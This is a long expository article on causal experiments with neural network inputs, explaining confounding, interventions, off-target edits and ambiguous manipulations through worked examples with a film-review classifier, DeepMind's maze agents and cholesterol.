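# Causal experiments on neural network inputs: interventions, confounding and what an edit really changes

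## What changing a network's input can and cannot show

In a causal experiment on a neural network's input, a researcher changes part of the input, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. For example, the researcher might swap "he" for "she" in a medical question, or raise a price in a simulated shop, and check whether the answer changes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fitted to examples during training. No programmer wrote its rules, and reading the numbers explains little, so much of what people know about these systems comes from testing them from outside.

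Such a test can support two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that the edit, the concrete change the researcher made to the input, such as replacing a word, changed this particular output. The stronger claim is that the target factor, the property the researcher wanted the edit to change, such as the patient's gender, changed the output. Researchers nearly always want to make the stronger claim, which requires the extra assumption that the edit changed the target factor and nothing else to which the network responds. A change in any other property along with the target factor is called an off-target change.

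Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists developed the theory that distinguishes these claims, mostly to study the effects of drugs and social programmes. An invented example is enough to introduce it.

### A model of some film reviews

Suppose a company has trained a text classifier, a network that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". A researcher wants to know whether the word "superb" makes the classifier more likely to return "positive". She has 1,000 reviews and the classifier's answer to each, and she records three variables for every review. X is 1 if the review contains "superb" and 0 if it does not. Z is the review's length, recorded as long if it exceeds 100 words and short otherwise. Y is 1 if the classifier returned "positive" and 0 if it returned "negative".

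To reason about causes she needs a structural causal model. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it, such a model has one assignment for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and from a noise term standing for everything the model omits, plus a probability distribution over the noise terms. For the reviews:

Z := f_Z(U_Z)
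X := f_X(Z, U_X)
Y := f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

In the second line, length is a cause of the word, since a long review has more room for any given word. In the third line, the classifier's answer depends on both the word and the length. It may depend on length because the training data contained many long complaints. The noise term U_Y covers the rest of the text. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation can't be reversed. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the model into a graph, here Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The strong assumptions in such a graph are its missing arrows. As Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no influence, whereas drawing one only allows for an influence of some unknown size.

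Length is a confounder in this model, a common cause of the supposed cause (the word) and the outcome (the answer). A confounder makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. Here are the researcher's data:

| Reviews | Number | Classifier returned "positive" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without "superb" | 540 | 378 | 0.70 |
| Short, with "superb" | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
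| Long, without "superb" | 160 | 48 | 0.30 |
| Long, with "superb" | 240 | 96 | 0.40 |

### Finding a word and putting it there

The classifier returned "positive" for 144 of the 300 reviews that contain "superb" (48%) and for 426 of the 700 that don't (about 61%), a share 13 percentage points lower for reviews with the word. But among short reviews, the share is ten points higher for those with the word, and the same is true among long reviews. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 80% of the reviews with "superb" are long, and the classifier seldom returns "positive" for long reviews.

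The share of 0.48 is P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability of a positive answer given that a review happens to contain the word. The researcher wants P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability if somebody put the word into every review regardless of length. Pearl introduced the do-notation to distinguish the two. An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, it replaces the second line with X := 1 and leaves the other lines unchanged; in the graph, it deletes the arrow from Z to X. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, illustrate the difference with ice cream sales and violent crime, both of which rise in hot weather. Days with low ice cream sales have less crime, but shutting every ice cream shop would not reduce crime.

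The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between setting the factor to one value and setting it to another, here P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). To get it from the table, start from the altered model in which somebody has set X, and write the probability of a positive answer as a sum over lengths. Each length contributes the share of positive answers at that length, times the proportion of reviews of that length among those with X = x. Since length no longer influences the word in the altered model, that proportion is simply the proportion of all reviews that have that length. The intervention has also left two things as they were: the mix of lengths, and the way the classifier responds to a given word and length. So the researcher may read both from the original data, and the result is the adjustment formula:

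P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) has the same form with P(z | x) in place of P(z), and the whole correction lies in that one factor. The table has 60% short reviews and 40% long ones, so:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.64
P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.54

The average treatment effect is 0.10, whereas the raw comparison is negative. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show the same reversal in a medical example with 700 patients. Adjusted for gender, the recovery rate is 0.832 with the drug and 0.782 without it, although the unadjusted figures make the drug look harmful.

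The formula gives the right answer only if the graph is correct. Suppose that the arrow between word and length ran the other way, because writers who use "superb" go on to justify it at length. The word would then have part of its effect through length, and adjusting for length would remove that part from the estimate. With no arrow into X, no adjustment would be needed, and the total effect of the word would be the raw difference of minus 13 points. The same thousand reviews give plus 10 under the first graph and minus 13 under the second, and choosing between the graphs requires knowledge of how people write reviews.

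### What must hold when there is no experiment

An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its exact value. In Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data must also imply the same effect. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, similarly describe an effect as identifiable when the data are compatible with only one value of it.

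Identifiability fails because a rival model of the film reviews, in which the word "superb" has no effect on the classifier, can produce the researcher's table exactly. In this model, the writer's unrecorded opinion of the film influences both the choice of "superb" and the rest of the wording. Suppose that, among both short and long reviews, writers who liked the film wrote 80% of those with "superb" and 60% of those without it. Suppose also that the classifier returns "positive" for 90% of short reviews by writers who liked the film and 40% of short reviews by the others, and that for long reviews these figures are 50% and 0%. The positive share of short reviews is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 with the word and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 without it. The same calculation for long reviews gives 0.40 and 0.30. These are the shares in the researcher's table, so more reviews in the same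 proportions would not help her decide whether the true effect is zero or 0.10.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the recorded variables is itself recorded, which rules out an unrecorded common cause as a rival explanation. In a structural causal model, this means that the noise terms are independent. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023) motivate the assumption in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* by arguing that if two noise terms depend on each other, some causal relation must explain the dependence, and the modeller should add it explicitly. Given causal sufficiency and a known graph without loops, every causal effect among the recorded variables is identifiable.

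No unmeasured confounding is a narrower condition than causal sufficiency, though the phrase is often used in its place. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare the two in *Causal Inference*. Causal sufficiency concerns the whole graph, whereas no unmeasured confounding concerns one effect. It requires that, among cases alike in the recorded variables, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how each would fare with or without it. Suppose a researcher records the length of each review and its number of typing errors, but not the writer's age, which influences both. Suppose also that neither age nor errors affects anything else. Causal sufficiency fails for her data, yet adjusting for length still gives the right effect of "superb", so the weaker condition is enough for a single effect. Statistics cannot confirm either condition; Pearl says that statistical methods alone can neither detect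 nor correct confounding.

The remaining requirement is overlap, which means that each value of the factor must occur with each value of the variables adjusted for. If no short review contained "superb", one of the shares in the formula could not be calculated from the data. The researcher's table barely meets this requirement, because a term with 60% of the weight is calculated from the 60 short reviews that contain the word.

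With text, guarding against hidden confounders makes overlap harder to achieve, a trade-off described in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024). A more detailed numerical summary of the rest of a text is less likely to omit a confounder, but some of its values are more likely to occur almost only with the attribute, or almost only without it. Estimates then depend heavily on a few unusual texts.

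Randomisation removes most of these worries. If a coin flip decides which reviews get "superb", nothing about a review influences X, so every arrow into X disappears, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. The researcher can then drop the assumption of causal sufficiency for this effect and doesn't need to adjust for length. Overlap holds by design, because every kind of review has a chance of either value. The effect is identifiable as the difference between two averages. Hernán and Robins also require each value of the treatment to correspond to a well-defined intervention. An ideal experiment meets this condition too, but only because someone defined the treatment carefully, not because of the randomisation.

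### The effect of an edit and the effect of a factor

A researcher with access to the classifier can do better than assigning edits at random, because she can run it on the same review before and after an edit. If the network always returns the same output for the same input, one run of each version shows how the edit changed the output for that review. If the output is partly random, as when a language model samples each next word from a set of probabilities, she runs each version many times and compares the frequencies. Averaging the effects over a collection of reviews gives the edit's average treatment effect for that collection. With this evidence, the claim that the edit changed the output is as secure as an empirical claim can be.

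But she probably wants to know whether the classifier responds to praise, and the word "superb" interests her only as a sign of it. So she replaces every existing "superb" with a neutral word, then adds the sentence "All in all I thought this was a superb film." to the end of each review. Assume the original model was right, so praise adds ten points at any given length. The added sentence has ten words, so it turns 250 of the 600 short reviews, those with 91 to 100 words, into long ones.

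Before the edit, the classifier returns "positive" for 540 of the 1,000 reviews. If it treats the 250 lengthened reviews like other long reviews, the count after the edit is 280 from the 350 reviews that are still short, 100 from the 250 lengthened ones, and 160 from the 400 that were already long, which is again 540. The average effect of the edit is zero, and a researcher who mistook it for the effect of praise would report that praise does not affect the classifier's output.

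Randomising the edit would not have solved her problem. If she took 100,000 reviews with the same mix of lengths and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to add the sentence, the expected difference between the two groups would still be zero. The larger sample would only make her more confident in that result. Randomising breaks any link between the sentence and what the reviews were like beforehand, but it can't separate the effect of the praise from the effect of adding ten words, because every review that gets the sentence gets both.

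In symbols, write the classifier's output as f(t, z, r), where t is the degree of praise, z the length and r everything else about the text, and mark the values after the edit with a prime. Then:

f(t′, z′, r′) − f(t, z, r) = [f(t′, z, r) − f(t, z, r)] + [f(t′, z′, r′) − f(t′, z, r)]

The experiment measures the left-hand side, which is the sum of the two brackets. The first bracket is the effect of the target factor, and the second is the contribution of the off-target changes. In the example, they average +0.10 and −0.10. Randomising the edit and averaging over many inputs gives the mean of this sum, which equals the target factor's mean effect only if the off-target changes have no influence or happen to cancel out.

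The theory does include the missing assumption, though textbooks tend to cover it only briefly. Camps-Valls and colleagues describe do() as an idealised manipulation that holds one variable fixed and leaves the system otherwise unaltered. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell acknowledge tacitly assuming that an intervention has no "side effects", and note that a drug might work differently on someone forced to take it against their religious objections. By definition, then, do(praise = high) has no side effects. Appending a sentence to the input is an attempt to carry out that intervention, and it can fail by changing something else as well.

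A better attempt would swap "decent" for "superb", which keeps the length the same. It may still change how formal the review sounds, or how often its words occurred in the training data. Some factors are easier to change in isolation than others. *CausaLM* (2020), which presents a method for explaining language models, treats adjectives as easy to replace or delete mechanically, whereas the political figure under discussion influences which topics a text covers, so changing the figure is likely to change much else. A worse problem is the ambiguous manipulation, in which the value a researcher sets doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes that produce the effect.

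Social scientists who study how texts affect readers faced the same problem, with people in place of the classifier. In an example from *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), respondents read randomly assigned descriptions of a political candidate. The analyst wants to know the effect of mentioning military service, but can usually randomise only whole texts. Lin and colleagues observe that randomly assigning texts to readers removes confounding from outside the text but not the correlations within it. They distinguish an isolated effect, which compares texts with and without an attribute while giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups, from a natural effect, which lets the rest vary as it usually does. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) similarly distinguishes changing the attribute that a reader perceives, with the text's other attributes held fixed, from assigning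 a label, which may also change other attributes.

*Text-Transport* (2023) raises a reasonable objection to always demanding the isolated effect. It estimates natural effects instead, on the ground that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and that it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would mean. The objection applies well when the question is how readers, or a classifier, will treat texts as people actually write them. It is much weaker when someone wants to say which property a network responds to, because a natural effect of optimism could come entirely from positive emotion, and a report that named optimism as the reason would then be wrong. The objection does show that for some factors nobody can write a text with the properties (t′, z, r), so no edit can isolate them.

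### Why rerunning the network does not close the gap

Networks are unusually good experimental subjects because a researcher can see what the same network does both with and without a change. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and nobody can observe the other outcome for that patient at that moment. Wang and colleagues call this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it forces medicine to work with averages over groups. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) studies agents, which are networks that act in an environment, in a simulator that can reset the starting state, run a sequence forwards or backwards, change the seed that generates all the randomness, or branch off a new history from any point. One person's vaccination can protect the neighbours, but this kind of spillover between subjects does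 not occur with a fixed classifier that starts afresh on each review.

Choosing a network's input removes even hidden confounding between input and output, because no unrecorded cause then affects both. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of the inner workings of language models, treats a network as a structural causal model. The input supplies the external variables, and the network's internal activations and outputs are the variables computed from them.

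But the variables in that model are the pieces of text that enter the network and the numbers it computes from them. Praise is not one of them, because it is a description that people apply to many different arrangements of words. Rerunning the classifier gives f(t, z, r) and f(t′, z′, r′) exactly, but the researcher still lacks f(t′, z, r), which requires a text that differs from the original only in praise. Resetting or copying the network doesn't help her write that text, or tell her which differences matter to a system that may respond to features no human reader would notice. Déletang and colleagues say that choosing hypotheses and experiments is the main challenge of their method. In their maze, where the type of floor was correlated with the reward's location, anyone could see the confounder, but they do not expect confounders to be that obvious in general.

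Rerunning the classifier on new edits lets a researcher test a suspicion. If she suspects that length matters, she can append ten neutral words, such as "I saw this film at the cinema on a Friday." The classifier now returns "positive" for 245 of the reviews that stay short, 75 of those that become long and 120 of those that were already long, or 440 in all. The neutral words lower the share from 0.54 to 0.44, while ten words with praise leave it at 0.54, so the effect she was looking for is the difference of 0.10. The comparison works because she suspected length and because the neutral sentence influences the classifier only through its length. If the classifier also reacted to the word "cinema", she would have to suspect that too and test it with another edit.

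## A maze agent that follows the floor instead of the reward

The film-review researcher could test for a confounder only once she suspected it. Déletang and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind chose settings where the right confounder is easy to suspect. Their agents move around small grids built from a few kinds of object and floor, such as keys, doors, grass and sand, and the analyst can change any tile and record every step. Off-target changes are rare because moving a reward to another tile leaves the rest of the grid as it was. The study shows how much a causal experiment can establish under nearly ideal conditions, and which difficulties remain.

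The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The analyst does not know how they were trained and can learn about them only by experiment.

### How the experiments work

At each step the agent observes part of the grid and acts, and the grid changes in response. Chance plays a role in both, but the simulator's seed, ω, settles it in advance:

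w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)
o_t = O(w_t, ω)
m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)
a_t = A(m_t, ω)

Here w is the state of the grid, o the agent's observation, m its memory and a its action. If the analyst repeats a run with the same seed but changes one value halfway through, every later difference from the original run is an effect of that change.

An analysis begins with informal trials that suggest a hypothesis. The analyst then picks a few variables, such as "the agent ends up on the left", draws a causal graph over them, and estimates the probabilities from many runs, typically 1,000. The estimates start from a flat prior, equivalent to adding one imaginary run for each possible outcome, so they never reach 1. If the agent succeeds in all of 250 runs, the estimate is 251/252, or 0.996. That figure recurs throughout the study's tables, and in many of those rows the agent probably never failed.

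### Grass, sand and a pill

The best-known of the six experiments uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the original mazes each type of floor always appears with the pill on the same side. The researchers trained agent A only on these mazes, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and side.

To test the agents, the researchers picked one of the matched mazes at random and tossed a coin to decide whether to move the pill to the other end. In a separate test, they changed the floor instead.

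| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, after do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, after do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, after do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, after do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

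Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill, though an observer would call both competent pill-finders. Moving the pill from right to left raises agent B's probability of going left by 0.992, but agent A's by only 0.009 (from 0.527 to 0.536). Changing the floor from sand to grass raises agent A's probability of going left by 0.983 and agent B's by 0.012. Wherever the pill is placed, agent A goes left about half the time because about half of the mazes have a grass floor.

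Anyone repeating the experiment should know that the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, agent A trained on mazes with either sand and a left-hand pill or grass and a right-hand pill. An agent that learned to follow the floor in those mazes would turn right on grass, but in the table agent A turns left on grass with probability 0.996. Either the text or the table has the labels reversed. The table is internally consistent, since agent A's figures for grass and sand are identical to its figures for pills on the left and right. Swapping the labels would not change the conclusion that agent A follows the floor.

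### If nobody had recorded the floor

In the original mazes, the agent's turn nearly always matches the pill's position, for both agents. An analyst who recorded only the turn and the pill's position could not tell the agents apart, however many records they collected.

An analyst who only watched the agent could not adjust for the floor, even if she recorded it. She would need to know how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is sand. If the floor is grass whenever the pill is on the left, as in the table, that combination never occurs, so overlap fails completely. Déletang and colleagues use the adjustment formula, but on runs where coin flips had already moved about half of the pills, which supplied the missing combinations.

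Randomising the pill works even if the analyst has no record of the floor. The analyst would still find an effect close to 1 for agent B and close to 0 for agent A, and so could confidently report that agent A does not respond to the pill.

She could not tell what agent A does respond to. Its turns would look random in her records, although she could rule out true randomness because the agent nearly always found the pill in mazes she had not changed. If she had also recorded which pills she moved, she would see agent A going to where the pill used to be. Something that did not move with the pill must be guiding the agent, and in such a simple grid the floor is the obvious candidate.

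An agent that pursues an object may be responding to only some of its properties. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach a goal of fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. An agent that succeeds in training could be looking for red things, crosses or only red crosses. They then tested 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Shape tended to matter more than colour. The choices were also fairly orderly. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. The experiment could separate shape from colour because the researchers built the objects from those two properties.

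### Pushing the agent, and moving the goal

An experimenter can also intervene on the agent's own position. In another maze, a tile at the start indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end of a wide corridor, and the agent must retain this information until it gets there. One agent has an internal memory and the other has none, yet both choose the correct end with a probability of at least 0.977. Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without memory was using its position as a reminder, by walking along the wall on the side where it would later turn. Near the end of the corridor, they pushed each agent across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

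After the push, the agent went to the wrong end nearly every time, as expected if the nearest wall determines its turn. The push might instead have simply confused an agent that had never experienced one, which would be an off-target change, but a confused agent would presumably choose correctly about half the time.

In a third maze, a square room, the researchers trained an agent with the reward always in the southern quarter. When they varied the reward's location, the agent collected it with probability 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The average of about 0.61 can mislead because it hides how much the probability depended on location.

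In the mimic experiment, two agents step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other copies it, with occasional errors. Watching them cannot show which one leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5. Pushing the red agent left lowers that probability to 0.361 if blue also steps left and raises it to 0.823 if blue steps right. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch because blue would still step left half the time if it were the leader.

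The calculation allows only two hypotheses, that blue leads or that red leads. If both agents were following an unrecorded signal, pushing red would have no effect on blue, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue leads. Pushing blue as well would expose the error, since red would not follow, but the analyst would have reason to run that check only if she doubted the assumption of causal sufficiency.

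Another of their results depends on a similar restriction. They calculate a probability of 0.992 that an unknown agent that took a red pill in one room would also have taken the red pill in the other. This assumes that every agent prefers either red or green, so the model excludes agents that prefer red in one room and green in the other.

### The door, the key and the reward

The last experiment tests which route a cause takes to its effect. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs a key to open a closed door. Agent A, trained with both open and closed doors, collects the key with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when it is open. Agent B, trained only with closed doors, nearly always collects it.

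The door confounds the effect of the key. Agent A obtains the reward with probability 0.974 in runs where it takes the key and 0.989 in runs where it doesn't. The key looks slightly harmful because agent A hardly ever skips it unless the door is open. When the analyst decides whether the agent gets the key, the probabilities are 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it.

To measure the influence of the door along the path door → key → reward, Déletang and colleagues chain the two links together:

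f(d) = Σ_k P(reward | do(key = k)) P(key = k | do(door = d))

f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234 for agent A and about 0.001 for agent B, so they conclude that agent A uses this path and agent B does not. The conclusion is sound, but the size of 0.234 is hard to interpret because the door also affects the reward directly by blocking the way, and the first factor of the formula does not account for this. The figure of 0.497 for an agent without a key averages almost certain failure at a closed door and almost certain success at an open one.

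Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines an effect along a path differently. The supposed cause stays at a reference value wherever it acts directly, and only the intermediate variable changes, to the value it would have had under the other setting. For the maze this means holding the door closed, say, while the agent collects keys first as often as it does at closed doors and then as often as it does at open ones:

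Σ_k P(reward | key = k, door held at d*) × [P(key = k | closed) − P(key = k | open)]

The paper does not report this quantity. The following calculation is not in the paper, but derives it from the published figures with two added assumptions. One is that half of the doors are open, which fits the overall success rate of 0.977, midway between 0.960 for closed doors and 0.995 for open ones. The other is that no agent gets past a closed door without the key. Agent A's success rates are then:

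| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed | 0.960 / 0.998 = 0.962 | 0 |
| Door open | 2 × 0.979 − 0.962 = 0.996 | 2 × 0.497 − 0 = 0.994 |

The bottom row gives an overall success rate of 0.995 for open doors, which matches the published figure. A closed door raises the probability of collecting the key by 0.998 − 0.513 = 0.485. With the door held closed, the effect along the path is 0.485 × 0.962, or about 0.47. It would be 0.485 if the agent never failed after collecting the key. With the door held open, the effect is 0.485 × 0.002, or about 0.001.

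The published 0.234 is the average of the two. It would be the right answer for an agent that looks at one door, decides about the key, and then meets another door whose state depends on a coin flip. The separate figures are more useful for judging how much agent A's attention to the door matters. That attention raises its success rate by 47 percentage points when the door is closed and makes no difference when it is open.

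Pearl notes that measuring these effects generally requires testing the same subject under both conditions. A simulator could do this without either assumption. The analyst could run the agent with the door open, note whether it takes the key, rewind the simulation, close the door and impose the same decision about the key.

Chaining can also mislead in another way, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates with an old philosophical example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, closing the door makes Agent A fetch the key, and the key gets it to the reward, but closing the door lowers the success rate from 0.995 to 0.960. On the assumptions above, blocking the way lowers the success rate by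 0.502, and the agent's response with the key restores 0.467 of that. An analyst who checked only whether the door affects the reward would find a change of 0.035 and could miss both of these larger effects.

### When either of two cues is enough

Removing a cause can also leave the outcome unchanged because another cause was enough to produce it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time would show no effect for either rock.

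Imagine an agent C in the T-maze that goes left if the pill is on the left or the floor is grass, and otherwise goes right:

| Pill | Floor | Agent C goes |
|---|---|---|
| left | grass | left |
| left | sand | left |
| right | grass | left |
| right | sand | right |

An analyst starts with a maze that has a pill on the left and a grass floor, and the agent goes left. She moves the pill to the right, and the agent still goes left. She puts the pill back and changes the floor to sand, and it goes left again. Neither edit had any effect in that maze, but she would be wrong to infer that the agent responds to neither cue. If she had started with the pill on the right and a sand floor, either edit alone would have changed the agent's turn.

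Varying both cues independently, with a separate coin flip for each, solves the problem here. Moving the pill to the left then raises agent C's probability of going left from 0.5 to 1, and so does changing the floor to grass. The actual experiment covered all four combinations, so it rules out this explanation for agent A. An agent like C would have gone left every time the pill was on the left, but agent A did so with a probability of only 0.536. However, each extra two-valued cue doubles the number of combinations, so ten cues require 1,024.

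Mueller is mainly concerned with researchers who switch off parts of a network to see which ones matter. A large network has far too many parts to test in every combination. It takes fewer tests to work in both directions, removing a suspected cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show why both are necessary. Removing parts one at a time can miss causes when either would be enough alone. Restoring them one at a time, in a run where all of them have been disabled, can miss causes that work only together. For example, if an agent went left only when the pill was on the left and the floor was grass, an analyst who started with a right-hand pill on sand would see no effect from any single edit.

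More data of the same kind does not help, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Three explanations predict its normal behaviour perfectly: it uses the first unit, it uses the second, or it uses both. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the question, because the two single-unit explanations are equally simple. Forcing the first unit to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which refutes the explanation that only the second unit is used. Doing the same with the second unit refutes the explanation that only the first is used, so the network must use both. The right interventions are easy to see in this example, but how to find them in a large network is an open problem.

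It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs in practice. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model in which several parts acted at once and each was fully sufficient. Causes in neural networks more often add up, so removing one has at least a small effect. There were confirmed examples of a related phenomenon, preemption, in which one part produces the effect and a backup takes over only if that part fails. Chen and colleagues have since found either-or connections in language models, typically between backup routes for the same function. Their method identifies these connections by comparing the results of removal and restoration, and it can mislabel causes that add up if one test is more sensitive than the other.

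### Who thinks of the variables?

All these experiments depended on someone thinking to test the floor, the wall or the key. Déletang and colleagues regard that step as the main challenge of their method and did not know how to automate it, though several groups have since tried.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to construct the explanatory variable. They add small random shifts to an agent's actions and record the total reward. The algorithm then learns to compress each run into a single number that accounts for the changes in reward. Applied to an agent that swings a pendulum upright, the method revealed that the agent did better clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. But people still choose which measurements the algorithm compresses, and the researchers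 expect that images would need further processing first. The method also changes the agent's actions, not its observations. In the matched mazes, pill and floor would therefore stay perfectly correlated, and the method could not show which one agent A follows.

For text, a language model can propose the variables. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues study models that make decisions about job, loan and university applications. A language model reads 30 applications from each set and suggests properties that might influence the decision. It then writes instructions for adding and removing each property, and another model discards properties whose edits also change something else. Statistical tests on up to 2,500 applications determine which of the remaining properties affect the decision. The procedure found, for instance, that one model was four percentage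 points more likely to invite applicants for interview if their Spanish was better, a preference that earlier manual studies had not covered.

This removes much of the work, but it can find only what a language model suggests as plausible after reading the applications. In a grass-and-sand maze, the language model would surely suggest the floor. It is less likely to suggest a pattern that influences the network but means nothing to a reader. Similarly, the check for off-target changes catches only those the judge detects. In one published example, an edit gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, and a model might respond to that unusual combination itself.

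Language models are not yet reliable at designing experiments, even when they are told what the variables are. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a complete list of variables and a limited budget for experiments, and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome in a simulated system with no hidden causes. In the version with linear relationships, the models held the other variables fixed while changing one only at the largest budget, where they did so at least once in 15% of attempts. Poor experimental design accounted for 94% of the errors that the researchers could trace. When the researchers supplied data from properly controlled experiments, one mid-range model found the correct causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 of 15 when it received the same amount of data from poorly controlled ones.

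## Total cholesterol and survey vignettes: one value, several underlying causes

In the maze, there is only one way to put the pill on the left, but many of the variables that people want to change can be set in more than one way. A doctor can lower a patient's total cholesterol in several ways, for example, and the patient may fare better or worse depending on which one the doctor chooses. Theories of causation differ in their details, but they all assume that when an intervention sets exactly one variable, it makes no difference how. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) used the cholesterol example to question this assumption in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*.

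### Two diets with the same total

In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has 150 units of LDL, 50 units of HDL and a 10% risk of heart disease. Each extra unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and each extra unit of HDL subtracts 0.2.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
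|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 50 | 200 | 10% |
| Diet A | 120 | 50 | 170 | 7% |
| Diet B | 140 | 30 | 170 | 13% |

A randomised trial of diet A would find that lowering total cholesterol by 30 units reduces the risk by three points. An equally careful trial of diet B would find that the same reduction increases the risk by three points. A third trial that gave each diet to half of its treated patients would find no average effect. Someone who recorded only total cholesterol could not explain why the results differed.

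If a share s of the reduction comes from HDL, the change in risk, in percentage points, is:

−0.1 × 30(1 − s) + 0.2 × 30s = 9s − 3

Spirtes and Scheines call the instruction do(total = 170) an ambiguous manipulation. It does not determine s, so it has no single effect. They suggest that an honest answer would be the whole range of possible effects, or "can't tell". A randomised trial instead produces one of the possible effects, and its results don't show that another diet would have produced a different one.

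### What the records can still settle

In Spirtes and Scheines's model, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is low and the other high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if only HDL is high and 0.8 if only LDL is high. Setting the total to medium can therefore result in a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, compared with 0.48 in the population as a whole. High HDL also raises the probability of another illness, Disease 1, from 0.2 to 0.9, and high LDL raises the probability of Disease 2 from 0.3 to 0.8. The researcher has records of total cholesterol and all three diseases but doesn't know that HDL and LDL exist.

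Spirtes and Scheines consider algorithms that infer possible causal graphs from patterns of correlation and return "can't tell" when those graphs disagree. If such an algorithm assumes that no manipulation is ambiguous, it wrongly concludes that changing total cholesterol would not affect Disease 1. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are each related to the total but not to each other, and if the total caused Disease 1, whatever connects the total with Disease 2 would make the two diseases vary together. But a diet that raised a patient's total from low to medium by raising HDL would increase the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9.

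Allowing for ambiguous manipulations prevents this mistake but leaves few definite conclusions. Four recorded variables give 12 questions about how changing one would affect another. Six have definite answers under the usual assumption that manipulations are unambiguous, but only two do if manipulations may be ambiguous. Those two answers are that Disease 1 does not affect Disease 2 and that Disease 2 does not affect Disease 1.

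In the second example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so its probability is 0.3 at a medium total, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease, though its effect on Disease 1 still depends on the diet. Six of the 12 questions now have definite answers even if manipulations may be ambiguous. For example, the researcher can read the size of the total's effect on heart disease directly from the records.

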